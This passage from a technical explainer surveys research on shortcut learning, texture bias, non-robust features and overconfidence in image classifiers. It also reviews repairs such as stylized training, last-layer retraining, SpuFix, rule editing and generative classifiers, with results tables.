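Two of these used images. In the first, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, and ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. The second used Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds. ResNet-18 was much more sensitive to the background than the background's reliability justified. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background or taking away its colour improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. This gives some support to Burgert and colleagues' objection about how much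 area the texture covers in cue-conflict images.

If we call a cue "available" only because a network relies on it more than it should, then using availability to explain that reliance is circular. The tests that changed the size of a cue avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which cue would be more available. The theory would have failed if enlarging an unreliable cue had made no difference.

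More recent work suggests that the two properties are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation to the training of very wide networks, to identify the patterns they learn most readily. By the paper's measure of availability, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the correct label increased. When several shortcuts affect the same label, however, this measure can't detect one that the network learns later than the others. That is a serious limitation for photographs of dogs, in which fur, colour and scenery may all indicate the label.

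### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

All the cues so far are ones a person could see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claim that classifiers also use real patterns that people can't see and that tiny changes can reverse. For two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

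over pictures x. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after somebody makes the most damaging small change allowed to every picture. A fragile feature, which they call "non-robust", is useful but fails this second test.

Their main experiment works as follows:

1. They train a network in the ordinary way.
2. They choose a new label for each training picture and change the pixels very slightly, until the network gives the picture that label.
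3. They save the altered picture under the new label. To a person, a picture of a dog may now look unchanged but carry the label "cat".
4. They train a second network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The table gives the second network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad categories.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
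|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most persuasive. If every dog picture is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will call every ordinary dog a cat. An accuracy near zero would therefore have refuted the claim. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, the only other useful information in the pictures.

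The second network must have learned patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, because its test pictures were untouched, unlike those in Carter and colleagues' pixel experiment. It may still have copied those patterns from what the first network had learned, since the first network chose the changes. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that fragile features cause every such error.

One reply from the philosophy of science is that the experiment is sound, but the patterns may be artefacts, which are neither real properties of the objects nor random noise. An artefact is a regular pattern that an instrument or procedure creates as it records or processes the world. It can be informative and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, which reliably indicates the train's motion, but a listener who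 thinks the horn itself has changed is mistaken.

Suppose most goldfish photographs in a dataset came from a website that compressed its pictures heavily. A classifier could then use traces of compression to recognise goldfish in the test set, which came from the same site, even though those traces have nothing to do with fish. The relabelling experiment can't rule this out. Networks of other designs also learned from the altered pictures, so the patterns are probably not a quirk of one network, but every network had data from the same source. A better test would use photographs from other cameras and websites, where patterns that belong to goldfish should still help but artefacts of collection should not.

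### Quirks of a single network

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and confirmed that networks can learn from the altered pictures. But they also found cases, which they call adversarial bugs, where a tiny change fools a network without using any pattern in the data.

To tell the two apart, they train four copies of the network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output before and after the change:

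score = distance between outputs for the original and altered picture / usual distance between ordinary pictures with those two labels

A score near 1 means that the change affects the copies as much as swapping one object for the other, while a score near 0 means that it fooled only the network under attack. A sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when the changes were very small, but most of those with larger changes used patterns that the copies had learned too.

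The bugs were also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied the small rotations, crops and colour shifts they had used in training, about 86% of the pictures designed to fool only one network went back to the right label, whereas pictures from an ordinary attack kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuous range. Their score depends on the assumption that separately trained copies learn much the same boundaries between labels.

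They also found a weakness in a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had tried to build a training set without fragile features. Under one standard attack, a network with adversarial training was 61.6% accurate, but a network with ordinary training on this set was only 2.0% accurate. By their measure, the set still contained fragile features.

Nobody optimises a distorted picture of a dog's face to fool a particular network, so we can't use these results to predict its label. The same check could still help explain the label. If several separately trained copies of a classifier all labelled the distorted dog "goldfish", the cause would probably be a pattern they had all learned from the data. If only one did, and a slight crop restored the correct breed, the label would more likely be a quirk of that network.

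### Confidence that grows along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that nothing in the design of a common type of network keeps its confidence low on strange inputs. The theorem applies to networks built from ReLUs, the usual layers of weights, and average or max pooling, which includes ResNet-50. The argument has four steps:

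1. For any input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, every logit is a linear function of the pixels x, logit_k = v_k · x + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k a constant.
2. There are only finitely many combinations of switches, so the space of all inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat borders.
3. Multiply every pixel by a number α and keep increasing it. The input moves outwards along a straight line, a ray, which crosses a limited number of borders and then stays in one region for good.
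4. In that region, logit_k = α × (v_k · x) + a_k. The gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α, so softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%.

For example, if there are only two labels and their logits differ by 0.2 × α, the top label's probability is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights in a region, which is almost always true. More importantly, it requires that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Softmax alone doesn't cause unlimited confidence. A different design, the radial basis function network, compares an input with stored examples and gives all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every example.

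They also scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 8.1, which produces values that no image can have. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the results. But at that scale about 88% of the values would be at the maximum, so the pictures were probably almost white and much alike. Testing many of them may therefore give little more evidence about valid images than testing one unusual picture.

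Tests on unfamiliar photographs are more relevant. The CIFAR-10 network's average top probability was 94.9% on its own test set, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, and between 73.8% and 76.4% on three other collections. The values for the unfamiliar photographs are far too high, since most of those pictures fit none of the network's ten labels. But they are lower than the value for the test set, whereas the theorem describes confidence that rises with distance. The ray argument therefore can't explain most of the overconfidence on real photographs.

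### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that predictions often become less confident as inputs become less like the training data. The predictions drift towards the best single answer a model could give without any input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. On ImageNet, this would be about 0.1% for most labels.

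In the proposed mechanism, training shapes the later layers to respond to combinations of features found in training pictures. An unfamiliar picture produces combinations that fit these layers less well, so its features shrink from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks examined, these constants together produced nearly the same output as the label frequencies.

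Kang and colleagues found the drift on eight datasets, using CNNs for images and a transformer for text. The image tests included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and drawings and sketches of ImageNet objects. They measured how strange the new pictures were by training a small model to tell them from the training pictures. They then compared each prediction with the constant answer, using the same kind of formula that Sridhar and colleagues used for missingness bias. They calculated the distance for each picture before averaging, because averaging the predictions first can hide confident errors. If a network confidently called half of the damaged pictures "cat" and half "frog", its average prediction would look cautious even though every individual prediction was confident.

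Their result is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem because their own theoretical analysis limits inputs to a fixed length, whereas the ray argument needs inputs that grow for ever. They don't claim that the drift always happens. It didn't happen for adversarial inputs, for example, and they say they can't yet specify exactly when to expect it. A network can also drift towards the constant answer without reaching it. The CIFAR-10 network in Hein and colleagues' tests became less confident on house numbers, but its confidence was still 80.0%, far from 10%.

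The hypothesis is weaker as a general rule if confidence sometimes stays high or rises as a picture gets stranger. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with near certainty, although this example comes from a collection of that network's errors. The repeated "bottle" answers on noisy pictures are harder to interpret. When a network's output is close to the constant answer, all the labels have almost the same probability and small differences between the constants decide which comes first, so the network should keep giving the same label. The "bottle" answers fit this, but the favoured category usually changed with the kind of damage, which a single constant answer can't explain.

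### Whether a distorted face is far from the training data

The ray argument doesn't apply to a picture of a dog with a distorted face, because the pixel values stay within the normal range and the dog's body and surroundings are unchanged. The picture may or may not be strange enough to cause the drift. Scrambling the entire head might produce combinations of features that never occurred in training, but warping a small area may hardly change the picture as a whole.

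An experimenter could find out by increasing the distortion in steps and recording the overall size of the 2,048 features and the top probability. If the features shrank and "goldfish" came first with a probability of only 1% or 2%, the drift would be a good explanation. The same network should then tend to answer "goldfish" for a sofa distorted beyond recognition, because its features would retain little of either picture.

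If the features kept their size and "goldfish" had a probability of 95%, the drift could not be the cause. A learned cue such as orange fur would be a more likely cause, and it can have this effect even when the input is ordinary. The invented classifier, trained on photographs of which 5% had a misleading colour, was almost 90% confident that an orange dog was a goldfish.

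## Changing the training or the model to reduce the errors

A change to a classifier or its training that removes an error gives some evidence about what caused the error. Jain and colleagues' retraining of ResNet-50 on half-blackened photographs is an example. Most repairs change several things at once, which makes the evidence weaker.

If a classifier confidently labels the distorted dog "goldfish", changing the training or the model could result in the right breed, another breed or the same wrong label with lower confidence. Accuracy rises only in the first case.

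### Photographs in the style of paintings

To make texture less useful as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly preserves an object's shape, but its surface no longer indicates its label. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the restyled ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the restyled pictures, so they still contained enough information to classify most of them, but it was no longer available in such small patches.

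Training on restyled photographs alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. Training on both restyled and ordinary photographs reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Performance improved strongly on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including the elastic distortion that resembles a warped face, although the training set contained none of these corruptions.

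The network trained only on restyled photographs did worse than the standard one on blurred pictures, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges. Robert Geirhos said in The Register's *Object-recognition AI* that such a network is still susceptible to adversarial examples.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared ResNet-50s trained in these different ways.

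| Training photographs | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Restyled | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both together | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both together, then ordinary | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias was slightly less accurate on corrupted pictures than the standard one, but it kept a larger share of its ordinary accuracy, 63% compared with 52%. The network trained on both kinds of photograph kept 61% with a much weaker shape bias, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require a strong preference for shape.

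### More shape without more robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by increasing shape bias in another way. They trained ResNet-18s on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program makes from photographs, and then on edge maps and photographs together. To keep the experiments manageable, they used only 20 ImageNet labels.

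A network trained on ordinary photographs labelled 63 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape. Training with restyled photographs raised this to 144, and training with edge maps raised it to 155. However, only the restyled photographs considerably improved robustness to corruptions, while the edge maps did not help consistently.

Classifiers handled corruptions best when trained on half-and-half blends of an ordinary photograph, with its texture intact, and a restyled edge map. This training produced much less shape bias than training on restyled edge maps alone. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that restyling helps because it makes the training pictures more varied, and that the stronger shape bias it produces is only a by-product.

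This is good evidence that increasing shape bias is not enough to make a classifier robust, but weaker evidence that shape features don't help at all. A network trained on both edge maps and photographs could use shape for the edge maps and texture for the photographs, and Mummadi and colleagues found that their networks learned texture features once the training included ordinary photographs.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

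In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) separately varied the training images, the training objective and the network design. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. One dataset contained large letters made up of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

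Classifiers rely on texture partly because of how training photographs are cropped. Standard training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece may show a dog's fur but not its outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Random changes to colour, blur and noise had the opposite effect to random cropping. The table shows the answers on cue-conflict images as these changes accumulate. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the shape and texture answers.

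| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Neither | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 76.6% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture as well | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 73.5% |
| More frequent changes and longer training as well | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 71.1% |

The new training raised shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, mostly by replacing texture answers with shape answers. It hardly changed the share of unrelated answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. It also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 22.4% to 30.5%.

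The image changes used in training affected shape bias more than the training objective did. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. Adding SimCLR's image changes to training with labels raised shape bias to 40.4%. That network was 76.3% accurate on ImageNet, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a form of attention made little difference to shape bias, which was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolutions.

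All these scores come from cue-conflict images, so Burgert and colleagues' objections to such images apply. The differences between networks are more trustworthy than the scores, because every network was tested the same way. The importance of image changes also fits the suppression study, where ResNet-50 handled shuffled pictures much better after modern training.

Hermann and colleagues then looked for shape information inside ordinary networks. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on its features just before the final averaging step. This classifier named the shape in 66.2% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, where guessing would give 6.25%. The features evidently held much of the information about shape, though it had little effect on the label the network chose.

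### Training on blurred or noisy pictures

When a classifier gets better at labelling damaged pictures after training, it may have learned new features or may be making better use of the ones it already had. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, continued training one copy of a vision transformer on 10,000 blurred photographs and another on 10,000 noisy ones. Although the title includes the word "adversarial", the researchers did not design the blur and noise to fool the model.

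Training on the strongest blur raised top-1 accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. Top-10 accuracy rose less, from 90.3% to 95.4%. Before this training, the correct label was already among the ten most probable for about 72% of the photographs the model got wrong, and much of the improvement came from moving that label to first place. Calibration error stayed at about 0.05. These figures don't show whether the remaining errors were related breeds or unrelated objects.

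Training on blurred photographs barely changed accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. Accuracy on intact photographs barely changed either. Restyling, in contrast, improved accuracy on many kinds of damage that were absent from training, perhaps because paintings vary in so many ways.

Gao and colleagues applied the model's final layer to the output of earlier layers to see what label it would give at each stage. After the model was trained on damaged pictures, the correct label appeared at an earlier layer. They also trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features of the intact and damaged versions of each photograph. The similarities were distributed almost identically before and after training on blurred pictures, so the researchers suggest that the improvement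 may not depend on fundamentally new features.

The suggestion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it very well because it measures how much blur disturbs the features within each model. Two models could have different features that blur disturbs equally.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already has useful features but gives them too little weight, changing the weights should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues do this in three steps:

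1. They train a network in the ordinary way.
2. They compute its features for a smaller set of pictures in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.
3. They discard the last layer, which holds the weights w and the constants b of the logit formula, and fit a new one to these features.

On the Waterbirds dataset, where the background usually but not always matches the bird, the method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a related test, a network trained only on photographs with matching backgrounds got 38.4% right on its worst combination. Without retraining, it got 94% right when the same birds appeared on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds as well as the scenery.

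Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment that joined digits to small photographs, and their results qualify the earlier finding that networks can ignore everything except the simplest cue. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder cue with high accuracy. When the digit always matched, a new last layer could not reliably recover the harder cue for cars and trucks. Retraining the last layer can't restore a feature that the earlier layers have not learned well.

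Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand pictures, which have unrelated backgrounds, improved accuracy on other Mixed-Rand pictures, on objects against black and on objects pasted onto paintings. Accuracy fell slightly on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. But all three improved tests use cut-out objects, so some of the gain may come from training on pictures with the same rough edges. Comparing the results with those of a layer fitted to Mixed-Same pictures, which place cut-out objects on backgrounds from their own class, would show how much. ImageNet-9 also has only nine broad classes, so these tests can't show whether the model would get a dog's breed right.

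The effect on texture was smaller. Fitting only the last layer to restyled photographs raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the increase from training the whole network on them. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. Fitting the last layer to restyled and ordinary photographs together raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for training the whole network on both. The last layer therefore accounts for part of the preference for texture, but most of the benefit of restyling seems to require changing the features too.

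Once the features are available, fitting the new layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor. It is harder to assemble a set of pictures in which the cue doesn't predict the label, because somebody has to know about the cue first.

### Subtracting the bird feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues already had a list of spurious components from their search of ImageNet, and used it for a repair called SpuFix that needs no retraining. It subtracts from a label's logit whatever its spurious components add:

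new logit_k = logit_k − sum of max(α_l, 0) over the spurious components of label k

In the earlier invented example, the feeder component added 7 points to the hummingbird logit, so SpuFix would subtract 7. If α were negative, SpuFix would leave the logit unchanged.

Another classifier has different features, so the list must first be translated:

1. For each spurious component, the program takes the training photographs of the label and finds the direction in the new classifier's contributions that varies most strongly together with α.
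2. These directions can overlap, so it projects each photograph's contributions onto all of the label's directions jointly. This avoids counting the shared part twice.
3. It subtracts the positive amounts from the logit, as before.

The table shows the average score on Spurious ImageNet, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
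| ConvNeXt-L, 1,000 labels only | 0.803 | 0.819 | none |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | none |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | none |

The large gain for the ResNet-50 is partly circular, because the researchers chose the test photographs for their high values of α, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts. The gains for the other models are better evidence that different classifiers share these cues, but those gains are small. For ConvNeXt-L, SpuFix closed only about 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

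The score depends only on the probability of the spurious label, not on which label replaces it. In a picture of a bee on a bird feeder, lowering the probability of "hummingbird" might make "bee" the top label. If the feeder is empty, the list may have no correct label, and softmax shifts the lost probability to other labels that may be just as wrong.

The subtraction also affects real hummingbirds at feeders. If the hummingbird logit is 12 and its nearest rival's is 4, subtracting 7 lowers the hummingbird's probability from 99.97% to 73%, counting only these two labels. SpuFix does not subtract insufficient features, such as the orange of a goldfish, for which this problem would be worse.

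### Treating snow as road

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, change how a network processes one visual concept. They wanted VGG16 to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, and used a single edited photograph of a police van in which snow replaced the road:

1. They record the values that enter a chosen layer at the snowy positions, called the keys.
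2. They record the values that leave that layer at the same positions in the original photograph, where there is road.
3. They adjust the layer's weights so that the snow keys produce the road values, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers as input, with snow as (1, 0) and grass as (0, 1), and turns snow into (2, 0) and grass into (0, 3). Its output for road is (0, 5). The edit makes snow give (0, 5) too by changing only the weights that multiply the first number. Grass still gives (0, 3), but the output for a snowy lawn with input (0.5, 1) changes from (1, 3) to (0, 5.5), so the edit also affects things that partly resemble snow.

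The edit significantly reduced errors on real photographs of vehicles in snow, including vehicles other than police vans, but ordinary further training on the same edited picture did not. Accuracy on 246 ImageNet test photographs that contain snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer photographs labelled correctly.

In a second case, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made a CLIP model label household objects as iPods. Editing the model to treat the word as a blank area corrected all the errors, but the test used only six pictures.

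For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues automatically changed the material of objects and scenery in many photographs, for example by giving vehicles wooden wheels. They kept only photographs that the model had labelled correctly before the change, and calculated

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after it) / errors before the edit

If 50 changed photographs had wrong labels before the edit and 35 after it, the reduction in errors would be 30%. Editing with three example pictures of one label often reduced errors on other labels by more than 20 percentage points. Ordinary further training usually caused more errors on those labels than it corrected. This measure counts only a return to the right label, so it doesn't show whether the uncorrected pictures got a related label or a less confident wrong one.

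The snow edit is useful evidence about the cause because it changed how the network processed snow and left the vehicles' own pixels alone. However, it may have worked by making the network treat snow as road, which it associates with vehicles. Santurkar and colleagues found, for example, that VGG16 relies on roads to recognise race cars. If the edit worked this way, the network still relies on the spurious feature and now counts snow as an example of it, so a snowy field without a vehicle might score higher for "race car" than before. A person also has to choose which concept to edit, and snow would be a poor choice for labels that depend on it.

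### When another shortcut takes over

Last-layer retraining, SpuFix and rule editing all need someone to identify the spurious cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because two accounts of how a dataset arose can fit the training data equally well but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere. Without further information, no method can always tell which feature is the shortcut.

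The same paper describes a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that suppressing one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another, which they called the Whac-a-Mole effect. It adds that there is still no theory of when this happens.

The invented dataset of goldfish and dogs suggests how removing one shortcut can lead a classifier to learn another. Suppose the background, such as a glass bowl, matches the right label in 90% of the photographs, independently of colour. Once the classifier has learned colour and the average of 1 − P has fallen to 0.1, the background weight grows by about 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 per step. If colour is uninformative from the start of training, the average is 0.5 at first and the background weight grows by 0.4 per step. The outline weight also grows five times as fast, but that is only 0.05 per step, so the classifier comes to rely mainly on the background.

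Shortcuts don't always interact this way. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers trained on data with several shortcuts, suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one, but leaves how the two interact as an open question.

Ordinary evaluations can miss the problem. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that they mainly check whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, not whether it now uses meaningful features. If a repair stops a classifier from using the colour orange, a test with recoloured dogs would show an improvement even if the classifier had begun to rely on the bowl.

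### Classifiers that model the whole picture

A repair that needs no list of shortcuts could avoid this problem. Combining several networks, as in Carter and colleagues' ensembles, is one possibility. Another is to change what the model learns. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train a model to predict what pictures with a given label look like, and then choose a label with Bayes' rule:

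P(label | picture) = P(picture | label) × P(label) / (sum of the same product over all labels)

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from a picture when given its label. To classify a picture, the classifier adds noise to it several times and tests how well the model predicts that noise under each possible label. It then chooses the label with the smallest prediction error.

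An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut, such as the water behind a bird, separates the labels. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, so training still pushes it to learn the bird after it has learned the water. In the table comparing the two, "hard cases" are the worst-performing group, pictures from a new source, or both, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary: usual test | Ordinary: hard cases | Generative: usual test | Generative: hard cases |
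|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on the hard cases in all five datasets, but lost almost 11 points on the usual test for CivilComments. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its gains on hard cases were about what its higher accuracy on the usual test would predict, so they are weaker evidence that it avoids shortcuts. The ordinary image classifiers were ResNets, which differ in design from the generative models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

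Li and colleagues trained all these models from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer method reached 92.9% on the hardest group of Waterbirds, well above the generative method's 79.4%, but it started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used pictures with known backgrounds. The generative method doesn't need to know the backgrounds, but it is slow with many labels because the model must test each one separately. With 1,000 labels and ten noisy copies per label, it would need 10,000 passes through the network for one photograph.

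Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two labels, so these tests can't show whether the method prevents answers like "syringe". Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the listed labels. Suppose a distorted picture of a dog is extremely improbable under both "beagle" and "goldfish", but 20 times more probable under "goldfish" than under "beagle". If these are the only labels and are equally common, the classifier will give "goldfish" a probability of about 95%.
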